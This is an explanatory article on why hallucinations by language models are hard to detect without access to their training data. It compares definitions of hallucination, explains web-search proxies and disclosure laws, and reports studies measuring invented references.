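# Why language-model hallucinations are hard to detect without access to the training data

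## How a model learns from text, and why outsiders cannot read that text

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes by predicting, a piece at a time, how a text is likely to continue. Much of what it writes is correct, but some of it has no basis, and researchers call such statements hallucinations. Invented references are a familiar kind. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked several models to list existing titles in computer science. One answer was "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing". The title sounds right, but a web search for it found nothing. Two real papers have similar titles. One is almost identical but ends in "for Grid Computing", and the other is "Access Control in Cloud Computing".

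A reader who sees that title in a chatbot's answer must decide whether it appeared in the training text and the search engine missed it, or the model assembled it from parts. Agrawal and colleagues reasonably favour the second explanation, but they present the two real titles as only one of many possible sources. They could not check the training text, since the model contains no record of what it learned from and developers usually keep that text private.

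### From a corpus to a set of weights

A language model learns from a body of text called its corpus, or training data. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the input tokens. For any sequence of tokens, the procedure calculates a probability for each possible next token. The weights are random at the start of training, so the model's first predictions are worthless.

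The software then works through the corpus and compares each prediction with the token that actually follows. The usual penalty for a bad prediction is

loss = −log p(next token | the tokens before it)

Suppose the text so far is "the author of *Pride and Prejudice* is Jane" and the model gives the next word, "Austen", a probability of 0.2. The loss is about 1.6, but it would be about 0.1 if the probability were 0.9. The training software uses calculus to find whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss. It then moves each weight slightly in that direction before going on to the next stretch of text.

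Training does not record where a token came from. Each document makes only small changes to weights that every other document also changes, and the developer can release the trained weights without the corpus. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMOTRACE* that the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, contains 4.6 trillion tokens. The model has about 32 billion weights, so there are roughly 144 tokens of text per weight. A model can reproduce passages word for word if they recur often in the corpus, but most text has a much weaker effect on the weights.

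The model writes by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating. A title that occurred many times in the corpus will have a high probability at every step, but so may a title that never occurred, if each piece of it commonly follows the piece before. "Cloud Computing" is a likely ending for a title about access control whether or not anyone wrote the paper. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, attribute invented facts to this process, which favours fluent and coherent text over correct text. If asked where it found the title, the model generates its answer in the same way. Developers can train a model to cite documents from its own training data, and Liu and colleagues mention one such experiment, but ordinary training does not give a model this ability.

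### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a language model in stages, using different data at each stage. OLMo 2 32B is a convenient example because the Allen Institute has published everything that went into it.

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

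Pretraining, the long first stage, uses general text, largely from the web. Mid-training continues it on a smaller, more selective collection. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. For OLMo 2, this stage used sample conversations to imitate, pairs of answers in which one is better, and problems whose answers software can check. For the last two kinds of data, the training signal is a preference or a check instead of the next token, but it changes the same weights.

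Post-training data makes up less than 0.05% of OLMo 2's training data, but it still matters. When the model solved a problem from a mathematics contest, Liu and colleagues found one line of its calculation word for word in the post-training set. Checking whether a claim was in the training data therefore means searching the data from every stage of training, and that data includes more than web pages. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of AI companies on what they make public, the usual sources include licensed text, records of how people use a company's products, material that workers write to order, and synthetic text generated by other models.

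### Open-domain and closed-domain hallucination

Agrawal and colleagues define a hallucination as fabricated text with little or no grounding in the training data. On that definition a claim is grounded if something in the training data supports it and fabricated if nothing does. Whether the claim is true is a separate matter. (Alansari and Luqman use the word more broadly, for fluent output that is factually wrong or that lacks support from external evidence.)

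An open-domain hallucination is a statement that nothing in the training data supports, while a closed-domain hallucination is one unsupported by a particular document the model was given to summarise, translate or answer from. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a model correctly answers a question about the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, then adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The reference text for the question does not mention 1797, so the addition is a closed-domain hallucination, and anyone with that text can easily spot it. But the date may well have been in the training data, which would make it grounded by the open-domain standard, and the reference text cannot show whether it was.

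Many assistants now search the web before they answer, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Liu and colleagues give Bing Chat, Google's AI Overview and Perplexity as examples. The software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from the combined input. The reader can check anything the answer takes from a fetched page against that page, which makes it a closed-domain question. But the model can also use its weights to add a date, an affiliation or a second paper that none of the fetched pages contains, and the answer may not show which details came from the weights. Whether those details are supported is an open-domain question, and the reader needs the training data to answer it.

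### Why most corpora stay closed

Size is the least important reason outsiders cannot read a model's training text, although it is the most obvious. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 26,000 years to read the OLMo 2 corpus, but the Allen Institute has published it and a computer can search it.

The more important reasons for withholding training data concern what publishing it would expose. Wan and colleagues say that copyright suits against several developers discourage openness about training data; Anthropic settled one of them, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. Developers also license text from news publishers and online platforms under contracts that outsiders know little about, and of the thirteen companies in the index, only IBM names its licensed sources. Privacy is another obstacle, since a company that trains on its customers' conversations could hardly post them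 online. Liu and colleagues warn that their own search tool makes personal information in the OLMo corpus easier to find, along with copyrighted and toxic material.

Competition is another reason developers keep training data secret. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, argued in a lawsuit that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, say that developers used to publish more, and blame the change on competition and a wish to avoid liability.

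How far these pressures excuse anyone is debatable. Wan and colleagues observe that IBM earned every available point for transparency about data and computing while Mistral and Midjourney earned none, and conclude that much of the difference results from choice. That seems broadly right, although the comparison is slightly uneven. IBM puts the entire cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and a company that has spent far more presumably has more to protect.

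A few model families, including OLMo and the Swiss AI initiative's Apertus, come with their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the Swiss public consortium behind Apertus released the model's weights, data and training code together. Far more developers release only the weights. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none included the description of the data that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) likewise ranks Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta in the bottom half, although all three let anyone download their flagship models. Someone who downloads DeepSeek-R1 gets all of its weights but still cannot check whether a particular title appears in its training text.

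### What developers must disclose

The latest edition of the index, from December 2025, scores thirteen companies on 100 indicators. The average fell to about 41, from 58 a year earlier. Some of that fall probably reflects a harder test, since Wan and colleagues replaced 55 indicators and tightened others. Companies scored poorly on training data. Five indicators cover the data's size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any outside party has access to it, and whether the description would let others rebuild it. Companies averaged 15% on these, and eight of the thirteen, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored zero. They averaged 31% on the indicators about how they acquired the data.

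Another indicator is close to the question about the invented title, since both concern whether particular known texts were in the training data. It covers the overlap between a model's training data and the test questions its developer uses to measure the model. No company, including IBM, earned that point.

Two laws now require companies to disclose more about their training data than they do voluntarily. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) starts with the identity of the provider and the model, followed by the types of data and their overall size. The Commission says in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) that it aims for a "common minimal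 baseline".

The duty to publish a summary of training data began in August 2025. By March 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues had found five summaries to assess. Four passed, including those for Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. The Commission could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that the formal requests the Commission sent to leading laboratories later that month concerned their security practices.

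California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (Mondaq) lists the twelve items that developers must post. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a rough range is enough), whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material, the period of collection, and any use of synthetic data. The statute requires a "high-level summary" but does not define how detailed it must be.

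xAI sued to stop the law. A federal judge refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend it while the case continues, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. xAI asked an appeals court on 18 November to reverse that refusal, and by 28 November the court had published no decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The same article makes a point that matters more here than the outcome of the suit: the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

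### Why a summary cannot settle one claim

Suppose a developer complied generously with all of this and published a summary that gives the corpus size as three billion web pages, names the large computer-science publishers among the sources, and puts the end of collection at June 2025. If the only page with the cloud-computing title were deleted from that corpus, every statement in the summary would still be true. A reader therefore cannot tell from the summary whether the corpus contains the title, and so whether the title is grounded or fabricated.

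Naming more sources in the summary would not fix this. Crawlers miss pages, and developers filter what they collect before training on it, so a paper on a listed site may never have reached the model. A title can also enter the corpus through a bibliography on somebody's home page, which no summary would mention. A summary can rule out a paper that first appeared after collection ended, if the stated period is accurate and covers every stage of training. It can also change a reader's estimate of how reliable a whole class of claims is, such as those about computer science, but that estimate changes equally for the invented title and the real one beside it.

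Fabrication is also harder to show than grounding, because a single supporting document is enough to show that a claim is grounded, while showing that it is fabricated requires establishing that none of several billion documents supports it.

References are easier to check than other claims because publishers want search engines to find their titles, so the web can serve as a rough substitute for the training data. Agrawal and colleagues were less hopeful about other kinds of claim. Early in their paper, they write that a perfect evaluation would require the training data. In the conclusion, they write that without the training set it "may be impossible" to determine whether a model's output is a hallucination, and that the answer is "unclear even with such access".

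## Grounded is not the same as true

If a developer opened its training data and a reader found a claim there, the reader would know where the claim could have come from, but not whether it is true. Training data contains many errors, and a model can also produce a correct statement that nothing in its training data supports. Any claim therefore falls into one of four groups: supported and true, supported and false, unsupported and true, or unsupported and false.

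| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* | People use only 10% of their brains |
| **Ungrounded** | A guessed paper title that happens to exist | The invented title about privacy-preserving access control in cloud computing |

Without the training data, the choice of row for each example is an assumption, though a fairly safe one for Jane Austen.

The claim about brains comes from Agrawal and colleagues, who describe it as a common misconception. They count it as grounded if the training data mentions it and treats it as true. But training data that repeats the myth very likely also contains pages debunking it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for hallucination, counts a claim as grounded if any part of the training data supports it. Under that rule, a model could assert the myth in one answer and deny it in the next,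 and both answers would be grounded. So when the training data contains contradictory claims, we learn little about whether a claim is true from knowing that it is grounded.

A grounded claim can also go out of date. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 describes the Tokyo Games of 2021 when asked about the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is wrong because Paris has since held the 2024 Games, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination.

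### Correct claims without support

A model could be right without any support from its training data. Suppose no training document contained the real title "Access Control in Cloud Computing". A model asked for papers on the subject might still produce it in the same way as the longer, invented title, and it would be right only because somebody had written a paper with that title.

Agrawal and colleagues mention lucky guesses in a footnote and call them "quite rare". That is plausible for titles, since most are long enough that a guess will usually get at least one word wrong. But their remark is better read as a judgement than as a measurement, because their method could not have revealed many of these cases. It labels a title as grounded if a web search finds it, even if the model guessed it.

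Lucky guesses must be more common for claims with few possible answers. A random guess at someone's birth month is right about one time in twelve. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 10,923 prompts for measuring hallucination, includes questions about whether a number is prime. The correct answer to every one is yes, so a model that always answered yes would get them all right.

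A model can also work out a truth that its training data doesn't state, rather than guess it by luck. One of these prompts concerns the number 7411, which is prime. A corpus might not include that fact but still contain enough worked arithmetic for a model to learn how to test small numbers for factors. If the model worked out the answer correctly, it would seem wrong to call it fabricated. Agrawal and colleagues' definition uses the phrase "little or no grounding", which leaves unclear whether an answer is grounded when it follows from the training data but isn't stated there.

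Some evidence suggests that truth and support can differ in practice. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) studies a training method that adds noise to limit the effect of any single example on the weights. Annotators rated claims separately for truth and for support in a source article. In one group of outputs from a model trained this way, the averages were 0.43 for truth and 0.32 for support. The gap suggests that some true claims had no support in the article, although the rest of the training data may have supported them.

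### What a fact-checker can tell apart

A fact-checker with good reference works but no training data can tell whether a claim is true, but not whether the model learned it or made it up. Jane Austen's authorship and the title the model guessed correctly both check out, even though the model had learned only the first. When a claim is false, the fact-checker can't tell whether the model learned an error, like the myth about brains, or made one up, like the invented title.

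A web search can help a fact-checker tell whether a model learned a false claim from its training data or made it up. A popular myth appears on many web pages, so it was probably in the training data of a model trained on the web, whereas a newly invented title appears nowhere. A search helps much less with true claims, because a paper that exists will normally appear in the results whether the model learned its title or guessed it.

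Someone with only the training data would have the opposite problem. They could find the myth about brains in the corpus and show that it is grounded, without learning that it is false.

Agrawal and colleagues report that some researchers describe the distinction between groundedness and factuality as one between honesty and truthfulness, citing *Truthful AI* (Evans and colleagues, 2021). The comparison is helpful but inexact. In ordinary use, an honest speaker says what they believe, and nobody sincerely believes both that people use 10% of their brains and that they do not, but a corpus can support both statements. A corpus can also support a statement that left no lasting trace in the model's weights, and it is hard to say that the model believed such a statement in any sense.

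### Five definitions of hallucination

Even researchers who agree that groundedness and truth differ disagree about whether "hallucination" should mean ungrounded text or false text. Agrawal and colleagues use it for text with little or no grounding in the training data.

Bang and colleagues apply the term "hallucination" to output that is inconsistent with either the training data or the input. Their examples show that a claim can count as inconsistent with the training data even if nothing in the data contradicts it. In one, a model is asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and replies that the shop has a unique collection of novels. No training document denies this, but they count the answer as a hallucination because the training data contains nothing about the shop.

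Ravichander and colleagues define a hallucination as a fact that does not align with established world knowledge or with the context the model was given. For open questions, they test whether a fact is true by checking it against one source chosen for each task. They look up paper titles in Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, and software packages in the Python Package Index. For summaries, they check facts against the text being summarised. A fact that the text does not imply counts as a hallucination, even if it is true and would pass in an answer to an open question. They acknowledge that choosing a different source could also change whether a fact counts as a hallucination.

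In an appendix, Ramesh and colleagues use the strictest definition, under which a model hallucinates whenever it makes a claim that its training data does not support. They explicitly include correct claims. They also apply the test separately to each stage of training, so stating a fact that appears in the pretraining data but not in the fine-tuning data (the smaller set used to train the model further) counts as a "finetuning hallucination". However, a footnote to their introduction limits hallucination to *false* information that the training data does not support, which would exclude a correct guess that the appendix counts as a hallucination.

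Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to fit all such definitions into one scheme. Before judging an output, an evaluator has to specify three things:

- a reference world *W*, which fixes what counts as true and may be a document, a database, a game or the real world;
- a view *V*, the part of that world the model can see when it answers;
- a conflict policy *P*, which decides which source prevails when sources disagree.

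For an input *x*, a truth function then assigns each claim *c* one of three values, true, false or unknown. If *C*(*y*) is the set of claims in an output *y*, the output hallucinates if and only if

T_{W,P}(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

In their opening example, a model reads a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. If the passage is the reference world, the reply is a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but if the real world is the reference, the reply is correct. Their example for questions with no source document uses the real world as the reference. A model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature hallucinates, because Jon Fosse won it.

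A claim marked as unknown is not automatically a hallucination. In another of their examples, a model gives the population of Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*. They mark the claim as unknown because no document gives a figure. Under most definitions that refer to training data, that lack of support would be enough to make the claim a hallucination.

The word "grounded" causes similar confusion. In *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) gave models passages containing deliberate falsehoods, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They call "Rome" the grounded answer, because the prompt supports it, and "Paris" the factual one. When GPT-4 Turbo had to choose between two such answers without being told to rely on the passage, it chose the grounded one only 1% of the time. Its other answers were ungrounded in the prompt but true,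 and the training data almost certainly supported many of them.

### One title under all five

The table shows how each definition classifies the lucky title, "Access Control in Cloud Computing", with the myth about brains for comparison. The paper exists. The classifications are based on two assumptions: nothing in the model's training data mentions the paper or implies that it exists, and the training data repeats the myth as true.

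| Source of the definition | Is the lucky title a hallucination? | Is the myth about brains a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Bang and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Ravichander and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Yes in the appendix, no in the footnote | No |
| Liu, Gangal and colleagues | Not if the real world is the reference; otherwise it depends on the rules | Yes if the real world is the reference; otherwise it depends on the conflict policy |

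The unified definition gives no single answer for the title because the evaluator has to choose the reference world. If the evaluator chooses the real world, the model has not hallucinated, because the paper exists. If the evaluator chooses the training corpus, the answer depends on whether the evaluator also assumes the corpus is complete, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues assume about the source article in their summary example. Under that assumption, any paper missing from the corpus counts as nonexistent, so the title is a hallucination. Without it, the title is merely unknown and does not count as a hallucination.

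So the scheme can reproduce Agrawal and colleagues' verdict only by treating a real paper as if it did not exist. This awkward result suggests that "unsupported" and "false" are different complaints that are hard to combine. The scheme is more helpful with the myth. If the corpus contains both the myth and its refutation, someone has to decide which prevails, and Bang and colleagues' rule that any support will do is in effect a conflict policy. Making such choices explicit is a real gain, and it is most of what Liu, Gangal and colleagues claim for their scheme, but it does not settle whether the standard should be the world or the corpus.

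### The dispute over the name

People who use a model mostly need to know whether its answers are true. Agrawal and colleagues mention two New York lawyers whom a judge sanctioned for filing a brief that cited fictitious cases generated by ChatGPT. The court needed to know whether the cases existed, not what ChatGPT had learned from. A fictitious case copied faithfully from a bad website would have been just as damaging, and the lawyers would not have been harmed by a real case, at least on that count, even if the model had guessed it.

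Outsiders can also check whether an output is true. Ravichander and colleagues evaluated about 150,000 outputs from 14 models, including GPT-4, whose training data is closed. They could not have included GPT-4 if they had needed the training data to decide what counted as a hallucination. Two surveys from 2023, by Huang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, likewise extended the term to cover conflicts with real-world facts.

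Bang and colleagues object strongly to that extension. They argue that truth requires an authority outside the model, which can be hard to define and sometimes controversial, whereas each model's training data is a fixed standard for that model. Their main practical argument is that errors with different causes need different remedies. They discuss TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods. A model that fails it has often learned those falsehoods from its training data. They would call this a failure of factuality, since calling it hallucination would suggest that the model had invented something.

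Agrawal and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss remedies. A developer might reduce grounded errors by removing falsehoods from the training data, or by training the model on people's judgements of its answers. They are not convinced that better data would fix ungrounded errors. Deleting every mention of the 10% myth might well stop a model from repeating it, but deletion can't prevent the invented cloud-computing title, because that title has no source in the data.

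Another remedy is to train a model to decline to answer when it lacks the information. Bang and colleagues point out that this prevents made-up answers without adding knowledge. Their results show the difference in several models from 2024, which they tested on 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia.

| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong, of the answers given | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
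| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 53% |

Llama made fewer false statements but answered far fewer questions correctly. A developer who cares about invention would prefer its record, and one who wants a useful source of facts might prefer GPT-4o's. (Some researchers treat hallucination chiefly as a failure to admit uncertainty, which is a separate matter from both truth and grounding.)

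Grounding also matters when an answer is correct. If a model guessed one title correctly, a reader has little reason to trust the next title it offers, but a correct title it learned from many documents is better evidence of how it will do on similar ones. This difference matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a model for a whole bibliography, though someone checking a single reference can ignore it.

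The argument from remedies is persuasive mainly for developers, who can search and change their training data. An outsider who learns that an answer is false usually cannot find out whether the data is at fault, and could not correct it anyway. For the outsider, truth is the better test of whether to use a claim. Users and developers could reasonably keep different definitions, as long as each says which one they mean. But fact-checking a claim cannot show where it came from.

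Researchers who define hallucination by grounding often measure something closer to truth. Bang and colleagues assume that Wikipedia is in the training data of most advanced models, and their short-answer test marks an answer as hallucinated if it disagrees with the Wikipedia passage behind the question. A model that learned a different answer from another website would fail, even though its answer would be grounded by their own definition. They check longer answers against Wikipedia alone, because the whole web contains newer facts that the model could not have learned. A correct guess passes both tests even if nothing in the training data supports it. It would also pass the web search that Agrawal and colleagues used, and Ravichander and colleagues' lookup in Semantic Scholar, provided the paper is listed there.

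## Using web search in place of the training data

Agrawal and colleagues had to label thousands of titles as grounded or hallucinated without seeing any model's training data, so they searched the web instead. Many later studies of invented references use some version of this method.

The researchers randomly picked 200 of the 543 topics into which the Association for Computing Machinery divides computer science. For each topic, they asked each model for the titles of five existing references, which gave 1,000 titles per model. A program then searched Bing for each title in quotation marks. A title counted as grounded if Bing returned any result and as hallucinated if it returned none.

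| Model | Titles labelled hallucinated |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% |

These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the rates are now history.

### Invented references in newer models

Most later studies check references against curated indexes of publications, and some also search the web. These checks test whether a cited work exists, so "invented" here means only that the search found no such work.

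For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and checked about 332,000 titles against DBLP (a computer-science bibliography), Google Scholar and the wider web. The share of invented references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. GPT-5's share was 51%, slightly higher than GPT-4's in 2023, but the tasks differed. Xu and colleagues requested 10 to 30 references at a time, with authors and venues.

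Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, released up to May 2026, to supply it without searching the web. Invented references made up 55% of all responses and 35% of responses from the five models first released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10%, but it declined to answer 52% of the time, and 21% of the references it did give were invented.

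Products that can search the web tend to do better, though they still make things up. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, which covers cardiology, ChatGPT-5 invented no references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, it invented ten references, or 17%, all after the eleventh entry. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 195 of 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines were fabricated, about 7%.

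Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses cited by models with web search. They counted an address as hallucinated if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By that test, between 3% and 13% of addresses were hallucinated, depending on the model. They call these figures lower bounds, but that is doubtful because the test would also count a real page that had gone offline without being archived.

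All these rates apply to prompts that ask for references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models about the same topics without requesting references and found no recognisable citations in 3,030 responses. When Naser requested references in four academic fields, the share that were invented ranged from 11% for GPT-5-mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Those percentages depend heavily on how closely a reference must match a real one. Naser scored each match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The main results require 80 points, and a second set requires 65. Two models that Xu and colleagues also tested show how much the choice of task and threshold matters:

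| Model | Xu's test, computer science | Naser's test, 80 points | Naser's test, 65 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14% | 29% | 14% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46% | 34% | 12% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of invented references falls from 57% to 23% under the looser rule. That rule is probably more accurate about which papers exist, since 71 of 75 references that Naser sampled from between the two thresholds were genuine. But it still rejects a real title if the model gets both the authors and the year wrong, because a perfect title alone earns only 60 points. Current models therefore still invent references often when they work from memory, but we can't give a fixed rate for any one of them.

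### The argument for the proxy

Agrawal and colleagues call the quoted web search a "reasonable heuristic" for groundedness. Their argument has three premises, the last of which they leave mostly implicit:

- nearly every article title in the training data also appears in web search results, because publishers want people to find their work;
- titles are specific enough that they do not turn up on the web by accident;
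- the search engine finds a title if it is there.

If the premises hold, an empty search is good evidence that the title was absent from the training data. A successful search shows only that somebody published the title, so labeling it "grounded" also requires assuming that the model learned it from its training data. Agrawal and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that titles widely available online probably appear in large training corpora.

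### Are the titles in a corpus also on the web?

Nobody outside OpenAI can test this directly for GPT-4, but scientific papers allow an indirect test because they are a likely source of training text and their reference lists contain many titles. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched an index built from two scholarly databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers.

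The first pass matched 95.1% of the references. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the rest by hand, they found mostly non-academic works and titles that their software had misread. Removing those works and correcting the titles left 1.54% unmatched, before they had searched Google Scholar. Language models presumably invented some of those.

For academic titles, the premise looks sound to within a percent or two, not counting pages that have changed or disappeared since a developer collected them. It is less reliable for the manuals, reports and blog posts that Zhao and colleagues excluded. Bing has an advantage here because a general search engine covers more of these than a scholarly index does.

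### Do titles occur by accident?

Agrawal and colleagues published random samples of their labelled titles, 30 for each label from both ChatGPT and GPT-4. The titles that ChatGPT produced and Bing found include "Coding and Information Theory", "Network Service Assurance" and "Advanced Logic Synthesis". All three exist, but each is little more than the name of a subject, and the prompt already specified the topic. A model could easily produce such a title without having seen it. The premise is much more plausible for a more specific title, such as "Concurrent Programming in Java: Design Principles and Patterns".

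Bing also returns inexact matches for a quoted phrase, and the differences go beyond capital letters and punctuation. For four of the 30 ChatGPT titles, Agrawal and colleagues could find only a different or longer title. "Quantum entanglement for secure communication", for instance, matched what looks like a news headline about a breakthrough in quantum entanglement. If the same proportion held for all of ChatGPT's supposedly grounded titles, its hallucination rate would rise from about 60% to 65%, though 30 titles are too few to be confident. Even someone who can search the corpus has to decide how close a title must be to count as a match.

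More recently, invented titles have begun to appear on the web. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers in four large collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Xu and colleagues describe a title on hardware security that Google Scholar lists only because several papers cite it. They could not find the paper, and its volume and page numbers do not fit the journal. A search would still find the title, and Zhao and colleagues' rule accepts a work as real if several papers cite it.

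Invented references that have appeared in print probably cause few errors so far. Fifty of the passages that Topaz and colleagues used had been published with an invented reference, so they could check whether models would repeat it. The models almost never did, and when they fabricated a reference, it was generally a new one. The average similarity between their titles and the published fake ones was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.

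### Does the search find what exists?

Search tools sometimes miss real papers. Agrawal and colleagues later found a real title identical to "Intellectual Property Law and Policy in the Digital Economy", one of the 30 sampled GPT-4 titles that had been labeled hallucinated. Xu and colleagues checked 400 model-written references that their tool had marked invalid and confirmed that 392 were. Most of the other eight were either sources other than papers or works that the indexes cover poorly.

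Naser found a higher error rate, with 8 of 75 references that the search had classed as hallucinated turning out to be real. But that check was done by another language model with web access, which may be unreliable. Xu and colleagues tested their 13 models, with online search switched on, on whether 100 references from published papers were valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The model Naser used, GPT-4.1-mini, was not among them and may be better.

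A search tool can also get worse during a study. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used a language model as a judge to look up each citation on the live web, and found during data collection that its lookups were deteriorating. When a lookup failed, the judge tended to call a real work fabricated, so Naboulsi treats the rates from that period as upper bounds. The same reasoning applies to any test that counts an empty result as evidence of invention, because failed searches raise the measured hallucination rate.

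An empty search result is stronger evidence that a reference is invalid when a model wrote the reference than when it comes from a published paper. Xu and colleagues also ran their tool on 2.2 million citations in papers published from 2020 to 2025, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants checked these by hand over about a month and found that 1,301 were valid, 490 pointed to non-academic sources and 739 were invalid. The flags were therefore correct 29% of the time, compared with 98% for references that models had written.

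The tool performed no worse on the published papers, where it wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand citations. But nearly all the citations in those papers were real, so these few mistakes outnumbered the invented citations it caught. In the models' output, about half the references were invented. Failing to find a reference is therefore good evidence that it was invented if it came from a chatbot, but much weaker evidence if it came from a human author's bibliography.

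### What the expert check showed

Agrawal and colleagues tested their labels by having four computer scientists each label 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One agreed with Bing on all 100 titles, and the other three on 99 each. This agreement is high, but with so small a sample the true rate of disagreement could still be around 5%.

The sample also came from GPT-4, the model on which Bing did best. All 30 of the GPT-4 titles that Agrawal and colleagues inspected in the "grounded" group had exact matches, but four of ChatGPT's did not. Agreement might have been lower for a sample of ChatGPT's titles.

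The main problem is that the experts also judged the titles by searching the web, which a larger sample would not change. Each title came with a link to a Google search, and the instructions also allowed Google Scholar. The experts were to mark a title as grounded if they found an exact match or one so close that the difference looked like human error. Their agreement with Bing shows that Bing finds the publications that a careful person finds with Google. Neither method uses GPT-4's training data, so neither can distinguish a title GPT-4 learned from a lucky guess.

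The labels cannot depend on the training data, because the search receives only the title. If GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B both produced "Random geometric graphs", the search would give both models the same label. But OpenAI and Llama's developer trained their models on different text, so the title could be grounded for one model and not for the other. Agrawal and colleagues list this as a limitation.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the labels follow the training data. Xu and colleagues found that models invented 28% of the references they dated to 2000 and 99% of those they dated to 2025, a year that most of the models' training data would barely have covered. In Naser's results, the rate was 27% in natural-language processing and AI, where much of the literature is free online, and 50% in structural engineering, where much of it requires a subscription.

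We would expect both patterns if models invent titles where they have little training text. Indexes are probably also slower to list recent papers and cover subscription journals less well, which would push the figures in the same direction, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 2000 and 2025. These averages over thousands of references make it more likely that empty searches usually indicate missing training data, but they can't confirm that any particular title was labeled correctly.

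### Why other claims are harder

References are unusually easy to look up. A title has one correct wording, which does not change after publication. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the cited work also either exists or does not. They describe science as arguably the best case for detecting hallucinations, because it has thorough indexes and layers of editorial review.

Searching for a reference's title can confirm that the paper exists, but not that the other details in the reference are correct. Topaz and colleagues examined references that named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, and found that only 52% had the correct author list. In the rest, the models typically kept the real first author and invented the others.

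Ordinary factual claims are even harder to check this way because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Instead of stating that Jane Austen completed the manuscript of *Pride and Prejudice* in 1797, as in the earlier example, a page might state that she finished *First Impressions*, her original title for the novel, in August of that year, or that she was 21 when she completed the first draft. A quoted search for the original sentence would miss both versions, so an empty result would be very weak evidence that the claim was missing from the training data.

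Searching for "Austen" and "1797" without quotation marks returns many pages, but some of them are about a publisher who rejected the manuscript that year. Someone has to read the results and decide which ones support the claim that Austen completed *Pride and Prejudice* in 1797. They also have to decide what "completed" means, since Austen revised the book heavily before it was published in 1813, and a strict reader might say she had not completed it in 1797.

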